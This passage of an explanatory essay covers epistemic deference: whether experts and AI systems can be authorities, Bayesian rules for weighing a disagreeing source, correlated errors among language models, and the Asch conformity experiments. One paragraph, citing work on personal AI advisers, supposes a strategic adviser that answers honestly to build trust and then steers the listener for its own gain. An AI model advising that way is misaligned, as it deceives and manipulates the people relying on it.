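- that the expert is relying on something outside his field;
- that the evidence allows several equally rational answers.

The first condition matters most for perception, because an expert can't have taken account of something that only Sara has seen.

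He also ties expertise to particular methods. An astronomer can predict a comet's return much better than a layperson, but is no better at looking up and seeing whether it is there. Similarly, if a doctor concludes from a brain scan that a patient in terrible pain feels none, the patient can reject that conclusion.

Constantin and Grundmann discuss someone who looks on a clear evening for a comet that an astronomer has predicted will be visible, and can't find it. They think she may weigh what she sees against the prediction, because the astronomer's methods are no better than hers for telling whether the comet is visible. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, objects that by the same reasoning the astronomer would lose his authority if she did see the comet, which would be odd because his prediction was right. The objection seems less serious if authority covers particular methods, since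 the astronomer would still be the better judge of where the comet will be next month.

Keren bases his own defence on what it means to trust someone. Parents who trust a babysitter don't install hidden cameras. Similarly, he argues, someone who trusts a speaker has a reason not to check what she hears against all her other evidence. If the speaker said "Trust me" and the listener did, the speaker can't complain afterwards that she failed to weigh everything. Jäger replies that this describes what complete trust involves but doesn't show when it is reasonable. Trust also comes in degrees, so a person can relax some precautions and keep others.

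### A doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills

Lackey objects that preemption leaves people with no defence against a bad authority. A woman brought up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that they are her best guide to the truth, because she judges by beliefs they gave her. A churchgoer may regard her pastor as an authority on morals and hear from him that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her reasons, she has none left for rejecting the claim.

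Jäger notes that the first example is a problem only for accounts on which believing someone to be better placed is enough to make them an authority. If authorities must actually be better placed, the supremacists don't qualify. This is little practical help to the woman, because she can't tell that the supremacists aren't authorities.

Zagzebski replies that people can stop judging someone to be an authority. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills, the patient can stop treating the doctor as one. Grundmann also defends preemption, but he thinks this reply fails because a patient whose own medical beliefs no longer count can't use them to overrule the doctor. Similarly, someone who knows about the red lamp can't dismiss it because the wall looks very red. The patient needs reasons from outside the doctor's field of expertise or from other experts. For example, she could reason that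 she would probably have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. A layperson can also notice that an expert has contradicted himself, or that a weather forecast conflicts with basic physics.

But suppose the patient lives in an isolated community and cannot learn what other doctors think. Grundmann accepts that it could then be rational for her to believe the prescription, though the danger might be a reason to get a second opinion before acting on it. He defends this by pointing out that true expert claims often sound absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors. The host then opens another door, which has no prize behind it, and offers a switch. About 85 per cent of people stay with their first choice, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. The example gives us a good reason to distrust a feeling that something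 is absurd, but much weaker support for giving no weight to a patient's reasons for thinking that 4,000 pills would kill her.

### What people lose by setting their own reasons aside

Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers. On this *total-evidence view*, a person weighs an expert's word with everything else she knows, though it may deserve far more weight than her own judgment. Jäger also rejects preemption as a general rule, but he allows it in some cases, such as when a person has no idea of the answer and knows the authority to be highly reliable. The practical difference between preemption and the total-evidence view is therefore small unless a person has good evidence of her own.

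Jäger retells the philosopher Bocheński's story about learning to fly. Bocheński carefully planned a long flight and decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route. Then the instructor got into his own plane and left without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed. The instructor seems not to have considered Bocheński's calculations, which may have been good. On a total-evidence view, a trainee in that position can obey and still count his own calculations as some reason for doubt.

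Preemption also applies when the authority agrees with someone. Katherine Dormandy, whose argument Jäger discusses, thinks it is a mistake for that person to stop relying on her own reason for the belief. If her reason is independent of the authority's opinion, the two together support the belief better than the opinion alone. Preemptionists answer that the authority has often used the same reason already, so it shouldn't count again.

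Jäger's other main objection concerns understanding, which he takes to involve seeing how the reasons on a subject fit together and how much each one matters. A good teacher usually wants pupils to see where they went wrong, not to replace their reasons with "the teacher says so". Grundmann replies that a pupil can first accept the teacher's answer and then practise the reasoning to see whether it leads there. Once it regularly does, he has become an expert himself and can rely on his own understanding. This seems a fair description of how people learn mathematics, but it works less well with a source that can't explain its answers.

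### Whether an AI system can be an authority

In Jäger's fullest definition, an authority is someone whom a person correctly believes to be able and willing to help her with her aims in some subject, because the authority is much better placed than she is. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time wouldn't normally be an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. Authority also depends on the people and the subject, and it can change over time. For example, a grandmother who is no expert on fish can still be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe.

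Philosophers disagree about whether an epistemic authority has to be a person. In *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in a basic sense. Rico Hauswald, who has written about "artificial epistemic authorities", defines authority by how well a source is placed to supply knowledge. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees that some AI systems may qualify. They already give reliable advice and outperform experts at particular tasks, and, as with human experts, laypeople often can't follow how they work. Lange takes their success as a reason to reject definitions that require an authority to have beliefs and to intend to communicate.

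In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and character of the knower, to argue that AI systems can't have genuine expertise. They therefore reject the idea that people have an obligation to rely on a system because it is highly accurate.

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, raises a different objection, replying to Hauswald that large language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility or answer for what they produce. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, makes a related point about research. Philosophers of science widely accept that scientists have to trust one another, which takes more than reliance, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions. This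 account doesn't cover an AI system whose workings nobody can follow.

A friend who tells someone the time vouches for it and can be blamed if she made it up, unlike a stopped clock. Keren's defence of preemption relies on this kind of trust in a speaker, so it is hard to extend to machines. Raz's argument is easier to extend because it depends only on how often each source is right. A system's lack of responsibility is therefore not direct evidence that its output is false, though it may matter indirectly, since people who have to answer for their mistakes have a motive to avoid them.

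A track record also has to come from the same kind of task. Grundmann considers a calculator that displays "2+2=5". A user could reject the result because every textbook disagrees, but perhaps the calculator was only ever more reliable than her on hard sums, so she had no reason to defer to it on easy ones. It may be hard to tell which tasks an AI system is reliable on. Lange cites a 2023 finding by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions could change with the order of the options. A high average score may therefore be weak evidence that a model's answer to a particular question is correct.

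Lange argues that preemption is riskier with AI systems than with human experts. A system's general success may lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. The system also shows no hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis no longer understands why she believes it. Some of these concerns apply more to a program that only classifies images than to a conversational system, which can express doubt and offer reasons, though the user still has to judge whether those reasons are good.

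The opacity of AI systems is a particular problem for Constantin and Grundmann's argument. Sara can be fairly sure that Einstein had considered everyday experience, but users of an AI system often don't know what information it used. Unless they have some grounds for thinking that the system used their evidence, they have no reason to stop counting that evidence themselves.

Lange proposes that people defer by default to a system that has earned authority, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

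- The question lies outside the area in which testing has shown the system to be reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange presents this as a total-evidence view. In practice it comes close to Grundmann's limited form of preemption, because a user defers when none of the exceptions applies. Lange thinks that few current systems meet his standard, and that medical-imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous clinical testing come closest.

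### When you can see that the system is wrong

Suppose a driver's navigation system shows that the bridge ahead is open, but she has stopped in front of it and can see that part of the road is missing. Compare her with a man who photographs a mole on his arm. He can see that it is dark and uneven, and a program with an excellent record on such photographs classifies it as harmless. The system knows nothing of what the driver sees, while the program has the same view of the mole as the man. The positions have roughly these consequences:

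| Position | The bridge | The mole |
|---|---|---|
| Zagzebski's preemption | Stop treating the system as an authority here, or accept its answer | Adopt the program's answer |
| Grundmann's limited preemption | Believe her eyes, because the system lacks her observation | Adopt the program's answer, because it has already assessed the mole's appearance |
| Keren's account | Believe her eyes, because she has no reason to think the system has good grounds | Adopt the program's answer only if he has reason to think it has good grounds |
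| Total-evidence view | Believe her eyes, because a close look outweighs a map | Give the program most of the weight and his own impression a little |
| Lange's rule | Believe her eyes, because she has new evidence | Defer unless one of the four exceptions applies |
| AI systems are not authorities | Treat the display as evidence and believe her eyes | Treat the result as evidence, with no special duty to defer |

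If the man also knows that the mole has doubled in size since spring, he has evidence that a single photograph can't show. Grundmann, Lange and supporters of the total-evidence view would all let him take it into account. He also has good reason to see a doctor even if he thinks the program is probably right, because a mistake could be serious.

But he can't count "I can see that it's dangerous" as an observation. He sees the mole's colour and shape and infers the danger from them, much as the BAe 146 pilot inferred the 747's flight path. The program may well be better at that inference, even though he sees the mole clearly.

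## How much weight a disagreeing source deserves

The man with the mole may accept that the program judges photographs better than he does, but he still needs to decide how much weight to give its answer. If he knows how often each of them is right, he can work this out with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. To do so, he has to treat his own judgement as an instrument with a success rate, which Enoch thinks people can't fully do.

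### Choosing between two answers

Suppose Maya checks passports, deciding whether each photograph shows the traveller in front of her. She is right 75 per cent of the time and her colleague Omar 90 per cent, both when the photograph matches and when it doesn't. Assume their errors are independent, so Omar is equally likely to be wrong whether Maya is right or wrong. Over 1,000 travellers, only Maya should be right in 75 cases and only Omar in 225. Omar is therefore right in 75 per cent of their 300 disagreements.

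If Maya knows nothing else, she should switch to Omar's answer. But she is surer about some travellers than others. Suppose this one has an unusual scar that also appears in the photograph, and she is 95 per cent sure they match. In 1,000 such cases, she would be wrong in 50, and Omar would be right in 45 of those. She would be right in the other 950, and he would be wrong in 95 of those. They would therefore disagree 140 times, and Omar would be right in 45 of those disagreements, or 32 per cent. Maya should keep her answer, although her confidence should fall from 95 to 68 per cent.

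If *c* is a person's confidence in her answer and *s* is the source's accuracy, then

probability that the source is right, given that they disagree = (1 − *c*) × *s* ÷ [(1 − *c*) × *s* + *c* × (1 − *s*)].

The probability that the source is right is more than half when (1 − *c*) × *s* is greater than *c* × (1 − *s*), which simplifies to *s* > *c*. So she should switch when the source's accuracy on this kind of case is higher than her own confidence in this case. If the two are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right, which is consistent with the equal-weight view's advice for peers.

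The rule holds whether or not their errors are independent, although the exact probabilities depend on whether they are. Omar is right about 150 more travellers in every 1,000 than Maya is, so he must be right in 150 more of their disagreements than she is, however much their mistakes overlap. If Maya also made every mistake that Omar makes, he would be right every time they disagreed.

Maya has to compare Omar's confidence with the confidence she had before she heard his answer. If she lets hers fall to 68 per cent and then compares that with his 90, she will switch only because she has counted his opinion twice. Hearing Omar repeat his answer also gives her no new evidence, unless he has taken another look.

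Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derive the same rule for a person who works with an AI model. They add that the model's confidence scores can help if they tend to be higher when its answers are right. They show that this tendency, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, can make a less accurate model more useful than a more accurate one.

For example, suppose Maya is 75 per cent sure about every traveller. One program is right 83 per cent of the time but gives no sign of when it is likely to be wrong, so she does best by always following it, which gets her 83 per cent right. A second program is right 80 per cent of the time, but it marks half its answers "high confidence" and is right about 95 per cent of those and 65 per cent of the rest. If she follows the high-confidence answers and uses her own judgement for the rest, she gets 85 per cent right.

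### What a disagreement shows about the source

Maya knows Omar's record, but people often have to judge a source and its claim at the same time. Suppose her office installs a program that describes travellers from a camera image. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it works properly, in which case it is right 90 per cent of the time, and a 20 per cent chance that a fault makes it guess, in which case it is right half the time. She is 99 per cent sure that the man in front of her is wearing glasses, and the program's output is "no glasses". In 10,000 cases like this, the disagreements would divide up as follows:

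| | Program works | Program guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Maya right, program wrong | 792 | 990 |
| Maya wrong, program right | 72 | 10 |

Maya is right in 1,782 of these 1,864 disagreements, so she should still be about 96 per cent sure about the glasses. But the program works properly in only 864 of them, so the chance that it is a good source falls from 80 to about 46 per cent.

The result is very different if the question is whether the man is over forty and Maya is only 60 per cent sure that he is. If the program's output is "under forty", her confidence should fall from 60 to about 25 per cent, while the chance that the program works falls only from 80 to 77 per cent.

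When the program disagrees with Maya on an easy question, she learns more about the program than about herself, because a good program would rarely contradict her there. A working program would disagree with her about the glasses in about 11 per cent of cases and a guessing one in 50 per cent, so a disagreement strongly suggests a fault. On the question about age, a working program would disagree with her in 42 per cent of cases, mostly because she was wrong. That is close to the guessing program's 50 per cent, so a disagreement about age hardly helps her tell a good program from a bad one.

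The mistake about the glasses should also lower Maya's trust in the program's next answer. Allowing for the possible fault, she could expect the program to be right about 82 per cent of the time before the mistake, but only about 69 per cent afterwards. If she is 75 per cent sure about the next traveller and the program disagrees, she should now keep her answer, though she would have given it up before.

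How far Maya's trust should fall depends on how often she thinks a good source makes mistakes. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one answers at random. If Maya reasoned this way, the disagreement about the glasses would cut her estimate of the chance that the program was reliable from 80 to about 7 per cent. So someone who believes that a good source never fails will stop trusting one after a single obvious mistake, even if it is right nine times in ten.

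People seem to judge speakers partly by how plausible their claims are. Collins and colleagues had participants rate a person's reliability from 0 to 10, then rate him again after reading something he had said. One speaker was a nurse who recommended Valium for a severe cough. Surprising claims lowered ratings by about 1.1 points on average, and expected ones raised them by about half a point. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different sample, expected claims had much the same effect, but surprising ones lowered ratings by only 0.2 points, too little to tell whether the effect was real.

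A mistake on a question that people find easy isn't always good evidence about a machine's other answers. Reflections might cause a face-matching program to misjudge whether someone is wearing glasses, even if it matches faces better than any officer. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports a memory task in which participants tried to recognise an image on their own and then received a recommendation from an automated aid. Their trust fell slightly more after the aid's mistakes if they had already got the answer right. This is reasonable if the same images are hard for the aid and for people, because the aid then failed on an easy one. If not, the participants' own success is weak evidence of how serious the mistake was.

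### Several advisers who may share their mistakes

Suppose Maya is 90 per cent sure that a photograph matches, and three trainees who are each right 70 per cent of the time think it doesn't. By the switching rule, no single trainee's answer should change her mind, but the three answers together should if the trainees looked at the photograph separately and their errors are independent.

Maya starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a match. A trainee is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to reject a photograph that doesn't match as one that does. If three trainees reject the photograph independently, their ratios multiply to about 12.7, so the odds become 9 to 12.7 and Maya should be only about 41 per cent sure of a match. If the second and third trainees copied the first, only the first rejection counts as evidence, so the odds are 9 to 2.33 and she should still be about 79 per cent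 sure.

Even a suspicion of copying makes a unanimous panel much weaker evidence. If the trainees are as likely to have copied as to have judged independently, Maya should be about 74 per cent sure, which is much closer to the figure for copying than to the figure for independent judgment. Three independent trainees would all reject a genuine match only 2.7 per cent of the time, while three who copied would do so 30 per cent of the time. So if Maya is right, the trainees are much more likely to have copied than to have judged independently.

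Language models can share mistakes without copying one another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Part of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key, because two models that both gave the true answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

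*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is only rough.

Shared mistakes also limit how much people gain from taking a majority vote of many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. By comparison, if 15 independent advisers were each right 75 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote would be right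 about 98 per cent of the time.

A person who checks one chatbot's answer against another's should gain less confidence from their agreement than the number of chatbots suggests. Agreement can still be a good sign. In *More Isn't Always Better*, the predictions of five AI advisers were highly accurate when all five agreed.

A second person who makes different mistakes may be more useful than another similar model. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a method where a person and an AI system answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. If each person is right 75 per cent of the time, the system is right 80 per cent of the time and all their errors are independent, the method gives the right answer about 86 per cent of the time. The second person has to judge the case afresh, because someone who has heard the first person's reasons may repeat the same mistake.

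### Estimates on a scale

When the answer is a number, a person can combine her own estimate with the source's, giving more weight to the one that usually has smaller errors. Suppose she guesses that a face is 30 years old and a program estimates 40. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, but her errors have a standard deviation of 4 years and the program's have a standard deviation of 2 years. The standard deviation measures how widely errors spread, and its square is the variance.

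If the errors are independent, the most precise weighted average gives each estimate a weight in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. This is *inverse-variance weighting*:

- The person's estimate has a variance of 16, so it counts for 1/16.
- The program's estimate has a variance of 4, so it counts for 1/4.
- Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.2 for the person and 0.8 for the program.

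The combined estimate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 40, or 38 years, so the weight of advice is 0.8. Its errors have a standard deviation of about 1.8 years, slightly better than the program's 2. Averaging the two estimates equally would give 35 years, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the person would do better to adopt the program's estimate outright. Deferring completely would still lose her a little accuracy, because even a less precise estimate can help if its errors are independent.

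The brain seems to follow a similar rule when it combines the senses. When people judge the height of a ridge they can both see and feel, they rely mostly on sight if the image is clear and more on touch if experimenters make the image noisy. Allen and Goldreich (2026) concluded in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* that people also combine cues this way within the sense of touch. Their participants judged the size of a disk from the distance between their fingers and the way its edge pressed into their fingertips.

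In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, participants judged weight more precisely with sight and touch together than with the better of the two alone, but less precisely than the formula predicts. People have to decide how much to trust an adviser, so these results don't show that they weigh advice as well as their brains combine sight and touch.

These weights are best only if the errors are uncorrelated. *The Subjective Visual Vertical and the Subjective Haptic Vertical* stresses this condition for the senses. If the person's and the program's errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same make-up misled both, the best weight for the person's guess would be zero.

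A weighted average also makes little sense when two estimates are very far apart. If the program's estimate were 60, the formula would give 54. But with errors this small, a 30-year gap should almost never happen. It is much more likely that the program has failed or someone has mixed up two photographs, and then the right answer is probably close to one of the estimates rather than to 54.

### Where the calculation can mislead

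The hardest figure to find is usually the source's accuracy on the particular case. Maya may be 95 per cent sure about a traveller because the photograph is sharp and well lit, but Omar probably does better with sharp photographs too. If he is right about 98 per cent of them, she should switch to his answer, even though his overall average is only 90. When a person can't estimate the source's accuracy this specifically, she may have to fall back on averages.

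Even a correct figure for a source's average accuracy can be useless if one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 2 per cent of the moles that people photograph are dangerous, and an app labels every mole harmless. The app is right 98 per cent of the time, but its answer is no evidence about any particular mole, because it gives the same answer whether or not the mole is dangerous. Someone using the app needs to know how often it labels dangerous moles harmless, and how often it labels harmless moles harmless.

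The person's own confidence may also be wrong. Li and Steyvers assume it is well calibrated. But suppose Maya is right only 75 per cent of the time when she feels 95 per cent sure. If she follows the rule, she'll keep her answer, but Omar will be right in three quarters of those disagreements. If she is underconfident, she'll give up answers she should have kept. Misplaced confidence also affects what people learn about a source. Someone whose new medicine makes her see things will blame an accurate program for contradicting her.

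People seem to take both kinds of confidence into account. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that participants asked for an AI system's advice on a planning task more often when they were less confident in themselves, and also when they were more confident in the system. Both tendencies are in the direction the rule implies, but they help only if people's confidence is roughly accurate.

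A dishonest source's accuracy can depend on what the source wants the listener to believe. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that research on advice-taking typically treats advisers as passive and non-strategic. A car dealer might answer dozens of small questions honestly and then recommend whichever car earns him the most commission. His honest answers give the buyer little reason to trust that recommendation. If he would have praised the car whether or not it was sound, his praise is not evidence that it is sound.

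Hearing a claim from an unreliable source can sometimes be a reason to doubt it. In another model that Collins and colleagues describe, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, a listener should believe a claim less after hearing it from a source that is wrong more often than chance. Participants in two of Collins and colleagues' experiments responded this way to an unreliable speaker. But Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which an unreliable source is merely uninformative. A listener who suspects a lie also can't always assume the opposite is true, because a clever liar may tell the truth when he expects her to disbelieve him.

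Finally, the switching rule identifies the answer more likely to be right, which isn't always the one to act on. Suppose the man is 95 per cent sure that his mole is harmless, and a program that is right 90 per cent of the time for both kinds of mole classifies it as dangerous. The chance of danger is then about 32 per cent, so he should still think the mole is probably harmless. But if missing a cancer would be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, he should see a doctor whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. Likewise, after Omar disagrees about the traveller with the scar, Maya should still think the photograph matches, but she is only 68 per cent sure, so she has good reason to ask for a second document before she lets him through.

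## Experiments in which other people contradict what someone sees

Maya can work out how much weight to give Omar's disagreement because she knows how often each of them is right. People rarely know this when a friend or a group of strangers contradicts them. Psychologists have studied how people respond in that situation since the 1930s, first using a question with no clear answer and later using one that almost everyone answers correctly when alone.

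### A light that seems to move

A still point of light in a completely dark room appears to wander, because the viewer has nothing to compare its position with. Muzafer Sherif used this illusion, the *autokinetic effect*, in experiments published in 1935. He asked people to estimate how far the light moved each time it came on. When people judged alone, each person's estimates soon settled into a range, which might centre on two inches for one person and eight for another. When two or three of them then sat in the room together and called out their estimates, their ranges drew closer. People who started in a group and later judged alone mostly kept to the group's range.

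Nobody else was giving estimates in those later sessions, so these people had little reason to keep pleasing the group. They had probably treated the other estimates as evidence about a distance they couldn't measure, which is sensible for anyone who believes the light really moves. But the light may have looked the same to them as before, and they may have changed only how they turned a vague impression into inches.

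### Lines of plainly different lengths

Sherif's participants had no correct judgement to give up, because the light never moved. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, used a question with an obvious answer. He showed about eight male students a card with one line and a card with three, and asked each student to say aloud which of the three matched the first. Only one student was a real participant. The others had agreed beforehand to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials, choosing a line that was between ¾ inch and 1¾ inches too long or too short. The participant sat second to last, so he heard all but one of the others before he spoke. The others answered correctly on the first two trials, and they never argued with him or looked surprised.

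Another 37 students wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, and less than 1 per cent of those answers were wrong. Among the 123 students who faced the group, 36.8 per cent of answers on the 12 critical trials were wrong. That average covers very different people:

| Wrong answers out of 12 | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 24% |
| 1 to 7 | 59 | 48% |
| 8 to 11 | 29 | 24% |
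| All 12 | 6 | 5% |

Asch ran the experiment at three colleges. At one of them the participant often knew the others, sometimes as friends, but the error rates at the three colleges did not differ significantly.

Even in this easy task, how often participants gave way depended on the lines. They did so most often, on 54 per cent and then 51 per cent of occasions, when the group matched an 8-inch line with one of 6¾ inches. This was the group's smallest mistake in proportion to the length of the line, so participants seem to have yielded more when the group's answer was easier to believe.

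Some doubt was reasonable, too. Suppose a participant is 99.9 per cent sure of his answer and thinks other people judge such lines correctly 99 per cent of the time. If two of them look independently and both pick the same other line, the odds are almost 10 to 1 that they are right, assuming one of the two lines is the match. Asch's participants had weaker evidence than this, because the others spoke in turn and could have been copying the first speaker. A participant who noticed this had a reason to keep his answer, and so did one who decided after several trials that something was wrong with the group.

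### What one ally changes

In related experiments that he described in 1951 and 1955, Asch varied how many people contradicted the participant. One person had almost no effect. With two, participants gave the wrong answer 13.6 per cent of the time, and with three, 31.8 per cent. Adding more people beyond three made little difference.

When one of the actors gave correct answers, participants' errors fell to about 5 per cent. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter in an open textbook, likewise concludes that a single ally can weaken a majority's pressure. Some of the ally's effect lasted if that actor made an excuse and left the room, but if he joined the majority halfway through, participants yielded about as often as if they had never had an ally.

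An ally who confirms what the participant sees is evidence that his eyes are working. Errors also fell to about 9 per cent when the dissenter was even further from the truth than the majority. That dissenter didn't support the right answer, but he showed that people in the room could misjudge the lines, and the participant was no longer alone in disagreeing with the majority. We can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered more.

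### What participants said afterwards

Asch interviewed each participant straight after the experiment and then explained the trick. The people who had yielded gave three kinds of explanation, which match three of the changes that could have led the BAe 146 pilot to climb. A very few said the group's answers had looked right to them. Most said they had come to believe their own eyes were misleading them. Others had thought all along that the group was wrong, but went along to avoid standing out.

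Some of those who held firm were confident throughout. Others doubted themselves but still gave their own answers, because they felt the task required them to report what they saw. Counting only errors would miss this doubt.

These accounts are useful but not very reliable. A student who has just learned about the trick may find it less embarrassing to say that he doubted his eyesight than that he knowingly gave wrong answers. Participants who had yielded also underestimated how often they had done so. One who yielded on 11 of the 12 trials said he "suspected about the middle – but tried to push it out of my mind".

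### Separating evidence from approval

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard used an experiment, rather than interviews, to try to find out why people yield. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), they distinguished informational influence (yielding to evidence) from normative influence (yielding for approval). They repeated Asch's task with some participants face to face and others in separate booths, where they pressed a button to answer and saw the rest of the group's supposed answers as lights.

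Participants in the booths yielded less than those sitting face to face, but they still made far more errors than people judging alone. Since nobody in the group could tell who had disagreed, much of the remaining effect was probably informational. Deutsch and Gerard told some anonymous groups that the groups with the fewest errors would win a prize. Yielding roughly doubled in these groups, although the prize gave participants no new information about the lines, most likely because they felt obligated to the group.

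The separation is imperfect, because a participant in a booth may still want the experimenter's approval. John Turner and his colleagues objected more broadly that people expect to agree with others like themselves about something they can all see. If so, disagreement with such people creates real uncertainty, and the wish to belong is hard to separate from the wish to be right.

Deutsch and Gerard also found that participants yielded much less if they had written down their own answer before learning what the others thought. People may therefore yield less than usual in judge-adviser experiments, where they give a first answer before seeing advice. Answering first doesn't remove the group's effect, though. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2012), in *ERP correlates of social conformity in a line judgment task*, had participants choose a line, see four other people's choices and choose again. Participants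 were more likely to change their answer when the group had disagreed with it.

### Whether the result holds up, and what money does to it

In a 1996 meta-analysis, Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined the results of 133 studies of this kind from 17 countries. They found that yielding had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was more common in collectivist cultures. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that the average error rate across the 44 strict replications in that meta-analysis was 25 per cent.

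Results vary a lot between studies. In Britain in 1980, Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer tested students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry, who yielded on just one of 396 trials. A Bosnian replication found an error rate of 35 per cent, much like Asch's. According to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 59 per cent of the Bosnian participants yielded at least once, and they yielded more when the majority belonged to their own group. In Japan, Mori and Arai used polarised sunglasses instead of actors, so that people saw different lines on the same display. The women in the minority yielded and the men did not, but there were only 16 women and 10 men.

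Franzen and Mader replicated Asch's experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, each seated with five actors. Participants answered wrongly 33 per cent of the time when they were not paid for correct answers and 25 per cent of the time when they were. Some of the yielding in Asch's experiment may therefore have happened because he did not pay for correct answers, but payment reduced errors in the replication by only about a quarter. The actors also influenced participants' answers to political questions, where 38 per cent conformed. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem and personality traits, and only openness had a convincing connection with yielding.

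Robert Baron and his colleagues found in 1996 that the effect of a cash prize on yielding depended on how hard the task was. Their 90 participants identified men they had seen in pictures, after hearing two actors give the same wrong answer. Some could win $20 by scoring in the top 12 per cent. The prize cut yielding to the actors by about half, to 15 per cent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard.

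If people treat others' answers as evidence, then caring more about being right should make them rely on their eyes when they can see well and on other people when they can't. A wish to fit in wouldn't by itself explain why the prize increased yielding on the hard task. Franzen and Mader warn that the sample was small, but they describe another study with a similar result. In that study, 391 people answered trivia questions online while seeing the most popular answer, and rewards for correct answers made them choose the popular answer more often.

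### What textbooks leave out

Asch's participants gave the right answer on 63 per cent of the critical trials. About 76 per cent of them gave way to the group at least once, and 95 per cent defied it at least once. Asch concluded that what they could see had affected them more than the group had, although his results are often described as proof that people will deny the evidence of their own eyes to fit in.

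In 1990 Ronald Friend and his colleagues surveyed American social psychology textbooks and found that most played down participants' independence from the group. Richard Griggs later checked 20 more recent books. The Psychologist reports that 16 gave the share of participants who yielded at least once, but none gave the share who defied the group at least once. Only one discussed the interviews with participants. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how social psychologists portray human nature, calls this selective emphasis rather than fabrication. It adds that the task was so artificial that participants may have been unsure what they were supposed to do.

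In 2006, Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer interpreted the yielding differently. They argued that participants have several obligations. They should report what they see, but they should also take other people's views seriously and stay on good enough terms with the group to work out what has gone wrong. Someone who usually disagrees but occasionally goes along may be trying to meet all of these obligations. This explanation fits the many participants who yielded only a few times better than the six who yielded on every trial. The theory is also flexible enough to fit most patterns of answers.

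Neither criticism refutes the finding that people yielded to the group. People who were almost never wrong alone gave wrong answers more than a third of the time when others contradicted them. But a textbook that leaves out the nearly two thirds of answers that were correct makes self-doubt look much more common than it was.

### Modelling how a decision builds up

The few participants who said that the group's answers looked right raise the question of whether contradiction can change what people see. Researchers have tried to answer it with the *drift diffusion model*, which uses both people's answers and how quickly they give them. In this model, a person choosing between two options, such as whether dots are moving left or right, adds up noisy evidence for one or the other over time and answers when the running total reaches one of two thresholds.

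The group's opinion could affect this process in two ways. It could shift the *starting point*, so that the total begins closer to the group's answer and needs less evidence to reach it. This is a bias in deciding that exists before the person has looked at anything. Or it could change the *drift rate*, the average speed at which the total moves towards one side, so that the person takes in the evidence itself as more favourable to the group's answer.

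Both can produce exactly the same answers. Suppose the thresholds are at +1 and −1, with the group's answer at +1, and the dots favour neither direction. The model then gives these results, with time in arbitrary units:

| | Starting point moved from 0 to 0.4 | Drift rate moved from 0 to 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree with the group | 70% | 70% |
| Average time to agree | 0.68 | 0.95 |
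| Average time to disagree | 1.21 | 0.95 |

A head start makes people quicker to agree and slower to disagree. A change in drift rate leaves agreement and disagreement equally fast, at least in this simple version of the model. Researchers can estimate how much each bias contributed by fitting the model to thousands of answers and their response times.

### Conflicting results from the model

Markus Germar and his colleagues reported in 2014 and 2016 that other people's choices changed the drift rate. Toelch, Panizza and Heekeren (2018), in *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias*, asked 69 participants to judge the direction of moving dots while two arrows on the screen showed what two other players had supposedly chosen. When the arrows agreed, participants were more likely to choose that direction. In the model, this bias came from the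 starting point instead, and they found no sign that the arrows alone affected the drift rate.

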